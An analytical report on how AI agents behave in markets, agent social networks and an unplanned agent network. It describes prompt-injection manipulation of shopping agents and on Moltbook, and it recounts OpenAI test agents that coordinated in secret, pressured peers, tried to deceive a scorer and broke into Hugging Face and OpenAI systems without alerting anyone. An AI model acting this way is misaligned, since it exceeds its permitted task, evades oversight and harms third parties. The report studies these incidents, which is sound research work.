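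When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

This may be partly because agents tended to accept the first offer they received. The models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first offer 60% of the time in the contractor market and the third only 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

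Taking the first offer does harm only when a better one is still on its way, because businesses then gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food or cutting their prices. A marketplace could probably reduce the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. When the leading models chose among three identical businesses in search results, the order made almost no difference.

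The researchers also tested five kinds of manipulation by writing them into a restaurant's or contractor's description. Some used dishonest advertising, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings that competitors would give customers food poisoning. Others used prompt injection, such as a false system message ordering agents to choose a particular restaurant. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation, and GPT-4.1 did almost as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the dishonest advertising but had some trouble with the strongest prompt injection. When GPT-4o or two of the smaller open models did the shopping, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the open models.

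The companies have since released newer models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. But a model that was good at one part of the job wasn't necessarily good at another. Sonnet 4.5, for example, was the hardest model to manipulate but also among the quickest to accept the first offer.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system, without asking the employees for approval.

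Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs determined which goods changed hands, and the employees didn't know which one until the end. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the items.

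Stronger models got better terms. In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Across all four runs, Opus agents earned $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial in a market where the average price was $20.05 and the median $12. The gap was sometimes much larger. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid up its opening price of $60, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

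Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities. Opus was also slightly more likely to sell the items it offered, but that difference could have been due to chance.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that their deals were worse. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically for the two models, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A real preference could easily go undetected in a group this small, but the fairness ratings suggest that people don't recognize a bad deal if they haven't seen a better one.

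Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, so a well-written prompt may not make up for using a cheaper agent.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet again, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. Companies trying to profit from customers' agents would be harder opponents. Even in this friendly setting, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had correctly worked out his taste, but it hadn't learned from a short interview what he already owned.

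### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman is a live marketplace where agents can pay people to do things in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An agent can search for a person by skill, location and price, or post a task with a budget and wait for applications. The worker then sends proof, such as photographs, and is paid only if the agent is satisfied, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. People can also post tasks.

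The platform has reported more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But signing up takes a worker little effort, and independent evidence of paid work is scarce.

The best count comes from the site's first weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks on 20 February. Many tasks had places for more than one worker, making 12,049 places in total. The paper gives conflicting totals for filled places, but its figures imply that between 0.8% and 2.4% were filled. The site listed 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled.

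About a third of the tasks (99) were posted through MCP or another software connection instead of the website. People can use these connections too, so this doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post the tasks. Some accounts did behave like software. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another, named "Cursor Agent" after a programming tool, offered people software tasks. A third posted a task to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

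Workers could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent had posted a task, because the site labelled almost every poster as human, including all those that used software connections. They also had little protection against dishonest clients. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The Ars Technica reporter worked for two days and earned nothing. Some listings were fraudulent, such as offers of $12 to $15 for each new Gmail account.

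RentAHuman may have found steadier customers since. The company says on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it collects data for AI and robotics firms and helps run a laundromat managed by AI. Even if that is accurate, a few contracts with robotics firms would be a much smaller business than its sign-ups suggest.

### Agents that buy from software

Agents can also buy data and computing from other programs through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a third party called a facilitator records it on a blockchain. Sellers advertise in an online catalogue at set prices, so agents choose among listings instead of inviting bids.

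The payments are public, so researchers can examine them directly. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. Taken alone, these totals suggest that agents do a lot of business.

Only 15% of the payments went to a payee with no link to the payer that the researchers could find. In 21%, the money went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. The other 64% passed between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same unusual source had funded them. Some of these may be a company's ordinary internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of customers.

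Inflating the count is cheap because the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fees. Ling and colleagues calculated that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in fees.

The catalogue contained 25,163 offers on Base in June 2026, but these had only 811 separate payees between them. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 servers behind the offers, just over half still replied with a request for payment.

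The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services named in the catalogue. They couldn't identify most of the other recipients, so independent trade could have totalled anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million. Neither figure shows how often an agent, rather than a person's ordinary script, chose what to buy.

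## What do agents do on social networks built for them?

Agents on a social network read what others have written and decide whether to respond. They have no shared task, whereas agents in a market have something to buy, sell or finish. The largest social network built for agents is Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. It looks much like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, while people watch.

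Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete, and screenshots of their posts spread around the world. Researchers have since collected millions of posts and comments. In much of their work, they try to establish who was behind the famous posts and whether the agents affected one another.

### How an agent takes part

To join, a person needs an agent that runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes the repeating cycle that follows, known as the heartbeat:

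1. The agent wakes, at least four hours after its last visit, and checks Moltbook.
2. It reads recent posts. Moltbook sorts these into topic communities called submolts, such as m/gaming.
3. The model decides whether to write a post, comment on someone else's or vote on what it has read. It may do nothing.
4. The agent goes dormant until the next heartbeat.

An agent can follow other agents and can reply straight away when another agent mentions it. It earns points called karma when other agents upvote its posts.

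The owner can tell the agent to post at any moment, without waiting for the heartbeat, and can dictate the text. Other users see no difference between such a post and one the agent writes on its own. SKILL.md also affects the content, because it suggests topics such as "share something you helped your human with today".

### The exposed database and the sale to Meta

Days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database without logging in. It contained about 1.5 million API keys, the secret codes that agents use to identify themselves. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could use the opening to post as any agent, so the name on a post from those first days is poor evidence of who wrote it. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February with all the old keys cancelled, so owners had to reconnect their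 agents by hand.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and took its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta didn't disclose the price. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the team's way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory". Meta may have wanted the directory more than the posts, since the A2A protocol has no standard catalogue where agents can find one another.

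Moltbook is still running, with far fewer participants. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) tracked the site from its launch to 6 October. By then agents were adding roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. But only a few dozen agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time, and the number active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

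### Accounts, active agents and owners

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts, a figure that press reports often gave as its population. The number of agents that ever wrote anything was much smaller, as was the number of people behind them.

| What the figure counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million, later about 2.6 million | Early and mid-February 2026 |
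| Agents that posted or commented at least once | 184,909 | 27 January to 6 October 2026 |
| Agents active in the busiest week | About 124,000 | Launch period |
| Human owners | About 17,000 | Early February 2026 |

At first Moltbook didn't limit how many accounts one person could create, so a short script could add thousands. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that about 12% of registered accounts were ever active. That is probably too high, because they compare eight months of activity with an early count of registrations. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives a later count of 2.6 million registered accounts, which lowers the share to about 7%.

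Wiz's count of owners implies an average of 88 accounts per person. That average includes every account registered at the time, even those that never posted, so the average for active agents could be quite different. But fifty agents agreeing with each other on Moltbook could all belong to one person.

### Popular posts and short conversations

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments received about 62% of all comments, and most posts stopped attracting comments within a few hours. Spam probably explains part of this concentration, since bots had flooded a small number of posts with about 10 million comments. The researchers removed those posts from their main analysis and still found patterns close to those on Reddit and Twitter.

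This resemblance is weak evidence that agents socialise as people do. Moltbook can rank posts by votes, as Reddit does, so a post with a few early votes reaches more readers and can collect more votes. With this ranking, almost any group of participants would produce a few very popular posts and many that nobody notices.

Voting differed from human behaviour in one respect. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including that busy discussions attract more downvotes. Agents hardly ever downvote anything (0.31% of votes). The cause of the difference is still unknown.

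Agents commented often but rarely held a conversation. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments in the first weeks replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second did the same in return about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined ten collections of Moltbook data covering 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February. They put reciprocity at 2.9% and found that 65.6% of posts received no comments.

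This result is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' findings, although the two seem at first to disagree. In their discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically contained three comments, and only 13.2% of these discussions had no replies to comments. A discussion can contain such a chain even when almost all its comments reply directly to the post. In a discussion with 50 comments, for example, 48 (96%) might answer the post directly while the other two extend one of those answers into a chain of three.

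The MoltNet averages also include posts that weren't meant as conversation. About 57% of the posts were commands in mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading digital tokens in which each post contains a line of code. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of these commands, 96% of that day's posts. The commands give readers little to reply to, so they probably raise the share of posts without comments.

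### A test based on posting times

Moltbook's public data doesn't show whether a person prompted a post. Ning Li therefore looked at the timing. An agent that runs on its own should post at fairly regular intervals, because it wakes on a schedule. Someone who prompts an agent by hand is likely to do so in bursts, with long gaps for work and sleep. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts:

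CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Li classified agents by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Li treated agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified. For example, two agents might each post six times in 20 hours. The first leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours, while the second posts every hour for four hours and then waits 16 hours before its last post. Both average four hours between posts, but the first has a standard deviation of about 0.63 hours and a CoV of 0.16, so it would count as autonomous. The second has a standard deviation of 6 hours and a CoV of 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced.

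In the 12 February version of *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li applied the test to posts from the first two weeks. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. These shares depend heavily on the period and the rules. In the first version, five days earlier, Li had used a shorter period and required only three posts, and 26.5% of agents counted as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

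### Who started the viral posts

Li then looked for the first post on each of six subjects that had made Moltbook famous. Accounts that posted at irregular intervals started the discussion of consciousness, the promotion of cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism", a religion about lobsters and moulting. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the unclear range, with a CoV of 0.88, but Li attributed these manifestos to people, mainly because the manifestos' share of posts fell about sevenfold after the outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents.

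The other two subjects were secret languages and "my human". Li couldn't classify the accounts that started them. But "my human" is a phrase from SKILL.md, so thousands of agents may have picked it up from that file.

None of the six subjects started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li presents this as strong evidence that people were behind them, but it is weaker than that because Li could classify only four of the six accounts that started them, and only 15.3% of all the agents tested were clearly autonomous. If four agents were picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance that none was clearly autonomous (0.847⁴).

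Li mainly used the outage to check the test. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after Moltbook returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that agents run by people had come back first. But the 36.9% appears to be left over from the first version, since the later version puts the overall share at 54.8%. Li also contradicts the conclusion elsewhere in the later version, writing that the autonomous agents came back first.

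The outage may also have distorted the timing measurements. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the text are about 68 hours apart. If the calculation includes that 68-hour gap, an agent that posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, has a CoV of nearly 2, and Li's test would class it as human-influenced. The first version describes measuring the gaps between all of an agent's posts and doesn't mention leaving out the shutdown. If the shutdown was included, any agent active on both sides of it would tend to look irregular, which could explain much of the 87.7%.

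With more data, Li's other checks showed no clear relationship between the test's results and either content or ownership, so they no longer support the test. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to post promotional material and to have owners with no Twitter followers.

### What posting times can't reveal

Even a perfect measurement of timing would leave some cases undecided. An owner could write in SOUL.md that the agent is the prophet of a lobster religion and then leave it alone. The agent would count as autonomous because it preached on schedule, although the idea came from a person. An owner could also prompt an agent by hand at regular times, and that agent would count as autonomous too.

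A script can post with even more regular timing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the second comment typically came 12 seconds after the first. Li reasonably takes this as a sign of coordination, though it's unclear whether one person or several ran the accounts. The precise timing here points towards human direction, because somebody had set up the accounts to flood the site.

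The test can also err in the opposite direction, because agents don't have to post each time they wake. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of its visits, its CoV will be about 0.71, which is in the unclear range even if nobody prompts it. In Li's data, 82% of the agents had posted fewer than five times, which is too few to test.

There are better reasons to doubt that the famous posts were spontaneous. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Owners could dictate their agents' posts, and for several days strangers could post under any agent's name. The posts are therefore not good evidence that agents develop religions or hostility when left together, though this doesn't show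 that a person wrote each one.

### Whether agents influence one another

Li, Li and Zhou call what happens on Moltbook "interaction without influence". They converted each post into numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects had similar numbers. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with about 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and 20 it wrote afterwards. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones were. On average they weren't, and the results were much the same when they replaced the post the agent had commented on with a random one from the same day.

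The team also tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether each group moved towards the previous group's most popular posts and away from its least popular. Again, the posts moved no more than when the team shuffled the votes at random.

Feng and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about votes. They compared the posts of 9,214 agents with each agent's description of itself. After an agent's most popular post, the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, which they interpret as agents drifting from their stated personalities in response to approval. But they also found that agents' writing generally became less like their descriptions over the first week, so we would expect some decline after almost any date. The wave of token posts in February could also have lowered the similarity. Li and colleagues' result is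 more convincing on this point because of the shuffled comparison.

Other evidence shows more clearly that agents responded to what they read. mbc-20 posts spread into communities that had nothing to do with tokens, where Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme, 305 of them complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents also complained in communities that the token posts hadn't reached. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier study by Manik and Wang, which found that posts containing instructions others could carry out were more likely to attract warnings about unsafe behaviour.

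Feng and colleagues call the complaints norm enforcement. That term is too strong for 305 complaints about roughly 600,000 token posts, and the study doesn't show that the complaints made any agent stop posting tokens. But an agent does need some information about spam, from the site or from its owner, to complain about it.

Hostility spread within discussions too. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Some of this difference may be due to the subject, since a topic like politics can prompt hostile comments whether or not the original post is hostile.

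According to Ning Li, researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found prompt injection in 2.6% of Moltbook's early content. That figure counts attempts at manipulation, so it doesn't show how often they worked. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists studies that reported other attacks, including calls for agents to "liberate" themselves from their safety rules and coordinated efforts to steal API keys.

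These findings are compatible because they concern different effects. Li and colleagues looked for a lasting change in the subjects an agent wrote about, while the complaints and hostile replies were immediate reactions to text the model had just read. An agent can react strongly to a post, stop running, and restart four hours later with the same SOUL.md and instructions. Unless its software saved something from the exchange and supplied it again, the model would probably behave as before. Agents may well copy whatever they can see at the time, as De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, a study of agents on a public wiki.

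Agents can also behave alike without influencing each other. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage, and the simplest explanation is the suggestion in SKILL.md. Thousands of owners may also have told their agents to create mbc-20 tokens, hoping to make money. A researcher who saw only the posts might wrongly conclude that either behavior had spread from agent to agent.

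The lack of lasting influence does little to protect agents from attack, because an attacker who wants an agent's API key needs the agent to obey only once. If the agent handed over the key and then kept writing about its usual subjects, the method that Li and colleagues used would detect no influence.

It's less clear whether a few well-connected agents could spread false information through the whole network. De Marzo and colleagues warn that this could happen because a few posts and agents receive so much of the attention. *MoltGraph* (2026) also describes a site shaped by a few very productive agents. But Li and colleagues found that the most influential agents changed from day to day. When they posted questions asking which users mattered most, the agents disagreed and often made up answers. An attacker would therefore have trouble finding an agent that stays influential long enough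 to target, but could still try to get a post to the top of the feed.

### Assistants that message other people's assistants

By autumn 2026, companies were selling a more practical kind of network, in which agents exchange messages on behalf of people who already know each other. Legouge (2026), in *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail*, describes Ando, a workplace messaging service where agents have their own identities, join channels with human staff, talk among themselves and can join a discussion uninvited. TalkTo's *Messaging for agents* advertises a service that lets colleagues' programming agents pass work to each other. In the company's example, Sam's agent hands unfinished work to Max's agent and tells it where to find the notes.

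These agents usually share an employer, so they have less information to withhold from one another. Personal assistants are harder to connect safely because they may have access to their owners' email, purchases and calendars. The best known is Instinct, which can plan trips, buy groceries and cancel subscriptions. Its maker raised $1 billion in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026), but the service was still in a closed trial in October.

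The evidence that people use Instinct to contact other assistants is anecdotal. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces two users' posts from September. One user had told Instinct to ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. The other had told it to contact her boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise, and his assistant then texted him, apparently giving the surprise away. The Netflix post had 1.19 million views, which indicates a lot of curiosity about the idea but doesn't show how many people have tried it.

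The boyfriend's assistant may not have done anything wrong. It works for him, and an assistant that hides messages from its owner could cause worse problems than a spoiled surprise. But a human friend would know to make an exception for a birthday.

Hylak argues that ordinary access controls can't handle such cases. The software around a model can currently restrict it to one user's emails, whatever the model tries to do. But an assistant that answers other assistants' questions already has legitimate access to its owner's data, and has to decide what to reveal. For example, Hylak would like his roommate's assistant to be able to ask his own whether he has bought dish soap. His assistant has to look through his orders to answer, but he wouldn't want it to reveal his most embarrassing purchase. He expects that models will have to learn the social rules involved, because people who get constant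 permission requests eventually turn them off.

Developers could handle the dish soap question with a tool that reports only whether someone has bought a particular household item. They couldn't write one for every question a roommate might ask, so Hylak is probably right that assistants will need some judgement. But that judgement is vulnerable to prompt injection, because a message from another assistant can make an improper request look reasonable. It would be safer if the assistant that talks to outsiders couldn't read data that would do serious harm if it leaked, such as passwords or medical records. Hylak similarly suggests using a separate agent for therapy that has a lot of information about its owner but can't message a co-worker.

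## What happened when agents set up a network that nobody had planned?

People built Moltbook, connected their agents to it and often dictated the posts. But in July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own network during a security test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

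*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

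### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent has to use one particular flaw to retrieve secret text from its target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

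Many of the tasks had no proper solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to score. Some noticed that a service they used to install software also showed traces of other agents at work. Late on 8 July, one of them used this service to post a request for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

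Agents had set up an unplanned network before. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a board that agents in an ExploitGym run were using, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July after heavy use by agents crashed it, and the replacement erased the messages. The test resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about a day.

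### How the agents organised themselves

The agents were peers, and their first messages were mostly requests for help. They soon settled on a common format. A message usually opened with a word for its purpose, such as "ask", "answer" or "offer", followed by the names of the sender and the recipient. It often ended with the label to put on a reply. Many agents took names from their task numbers, which helped those with identical tasks find each other and form teams.

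By 13 July, agents had posted 37,386 messages sharing information or ideas and 19,261 questions or requests. Wijk and colleagues classified only 3,810 other messages as coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to wait. They sorted messages mainly by the opening word, so this count probably misses some instructions.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived and asked for its notes. The newcomer could use much more computing before it had to submit an answer. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects.

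The successor became the board's main coordinator. It decided that too many agents were duplicating work, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of them to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

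The coordinator was never in sole charge, however. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. These are rough estimates, because Wijk and colleagues had to combine two ways of deciding what counted as an assignment.

The coordinator wanted to run experiments that could ruin the task of any agent that tried them, so it told long-running agents to recruit others with little budget left. One recruit agreed to take part but then tried to delay by two hours. Its recruiter replied that the recruit's own task was already lost, that the result would "save hundreds" and that it should honour its commitment. The recruit apparently gave in, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment. In an earlier case, an agent volunteered for a risky test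 and never posted again, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Agents also made rules for shared files and computers. An agent could claim ownership of something, veto a plan or tell others to wait. These rules worked well when a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan. Agents also ignored instructions to wait, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its files after it had told everyone to hold off.

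Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. As with A2A's agent cards, a valid signature didn't show that the signer was trustworthy. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

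Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a lone agent probably could not have, however long it ran. One reason is that an agent could sacrifice its own run and leave the result for others. But the researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. For example, one agent predicted when the test machines would next restart, based on a single interval between two earlier waves of restarts. It persuaded others to hurry, but no restart came.

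The agents' main project was also based on a mistake. Within hours they could produce the secret text without doing the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. According to the investigators, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the text they had.

### From the board to Hugging Face

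The agents tried to deceive the scorer and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, OpenAI and others. The attack on Hugging Face began as one project among several. On the morning of 11 July, an agent posted a way into part of the company's systems, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. New coordinators divided the attack into "lanes" and assigned agents to them.

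Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Activity then fell sharply, but this doesn't prove that the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary participants stopped at the same time. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

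### Why agents joined when they knew it was out of bounds

The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the samples they checked that had concluded the attack was part of the test. They also searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one.

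Objections occasionally had an effect. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A third vetoed this, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. But the agents that respected this veto were already using a system they had broken into.

The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

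| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The best-supported explanation for why agents looked for another route is that they had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, which make up only 22% of the test. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up almost 50 times as often as the others. But impossible tasks can't be the whole cause. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents joined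 the board. Reasoning time probably explains part of the gap, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join.

A shared aim helps explain why the agents cooperated once they had met. Most were looking for a general way to get past the scorer, so one agent's discovery could help everyone. On Moltbook, by contrast, agents had no common task and rarely held a conversation. Self-interest doesn't explain all of the cooperation, though. Agents also gave away findings that no longer helped them, and Wijk and colleagues saw very little explicit trading of favours and no clear free-riding.

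The evidence for deference to peers is harder to interpret. One agent facing a risky experiment reasoned that "We should obey collective", and a quarter of the joiners in the table were following an assignment or a division of labour. But Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents may have used the example of others mostly as an excuse. Nobody ran the same agents without a board to see how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, so the size of the effect is unknown. Controlled experiments on copied cheating can measure it better.

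OpenAI suspects that training contributed. It trains models to launch subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool, and it thinks the models carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

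That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a model trained without subagents. OpenAI says that agents already had an improvised board while the research model was being trained, so a more direct explanation may be that the model learned to use boards from the boards themselves. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training included collaboration, but the terms of their investigation didn't allow them to look into it.

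The evidence suggests that impossible tasks triggered the network and that agents worked together mainly because they shared an aim. Deference clearly influenced some agents' decisions, particularly when recruiters pressured them. Training as subagents could explain why agents took instructions from strangers so readily, but this remains a hypothesis.

### What the investigators could and couldn't check

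OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigation left out the boards in May, how the behaviour arose in training, and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, which lasted until 19 July.

Within those dates, the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. The findings about motives are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators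 couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to check the table of motives closely.

OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators say the cuts hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

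### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Most of the 100 agents that joined gave both reasons, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The search for answers was cited by 89 agents and learning about the scorer by 97. When the AI classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, but the investigators warn that the two were often hard to tell apart.

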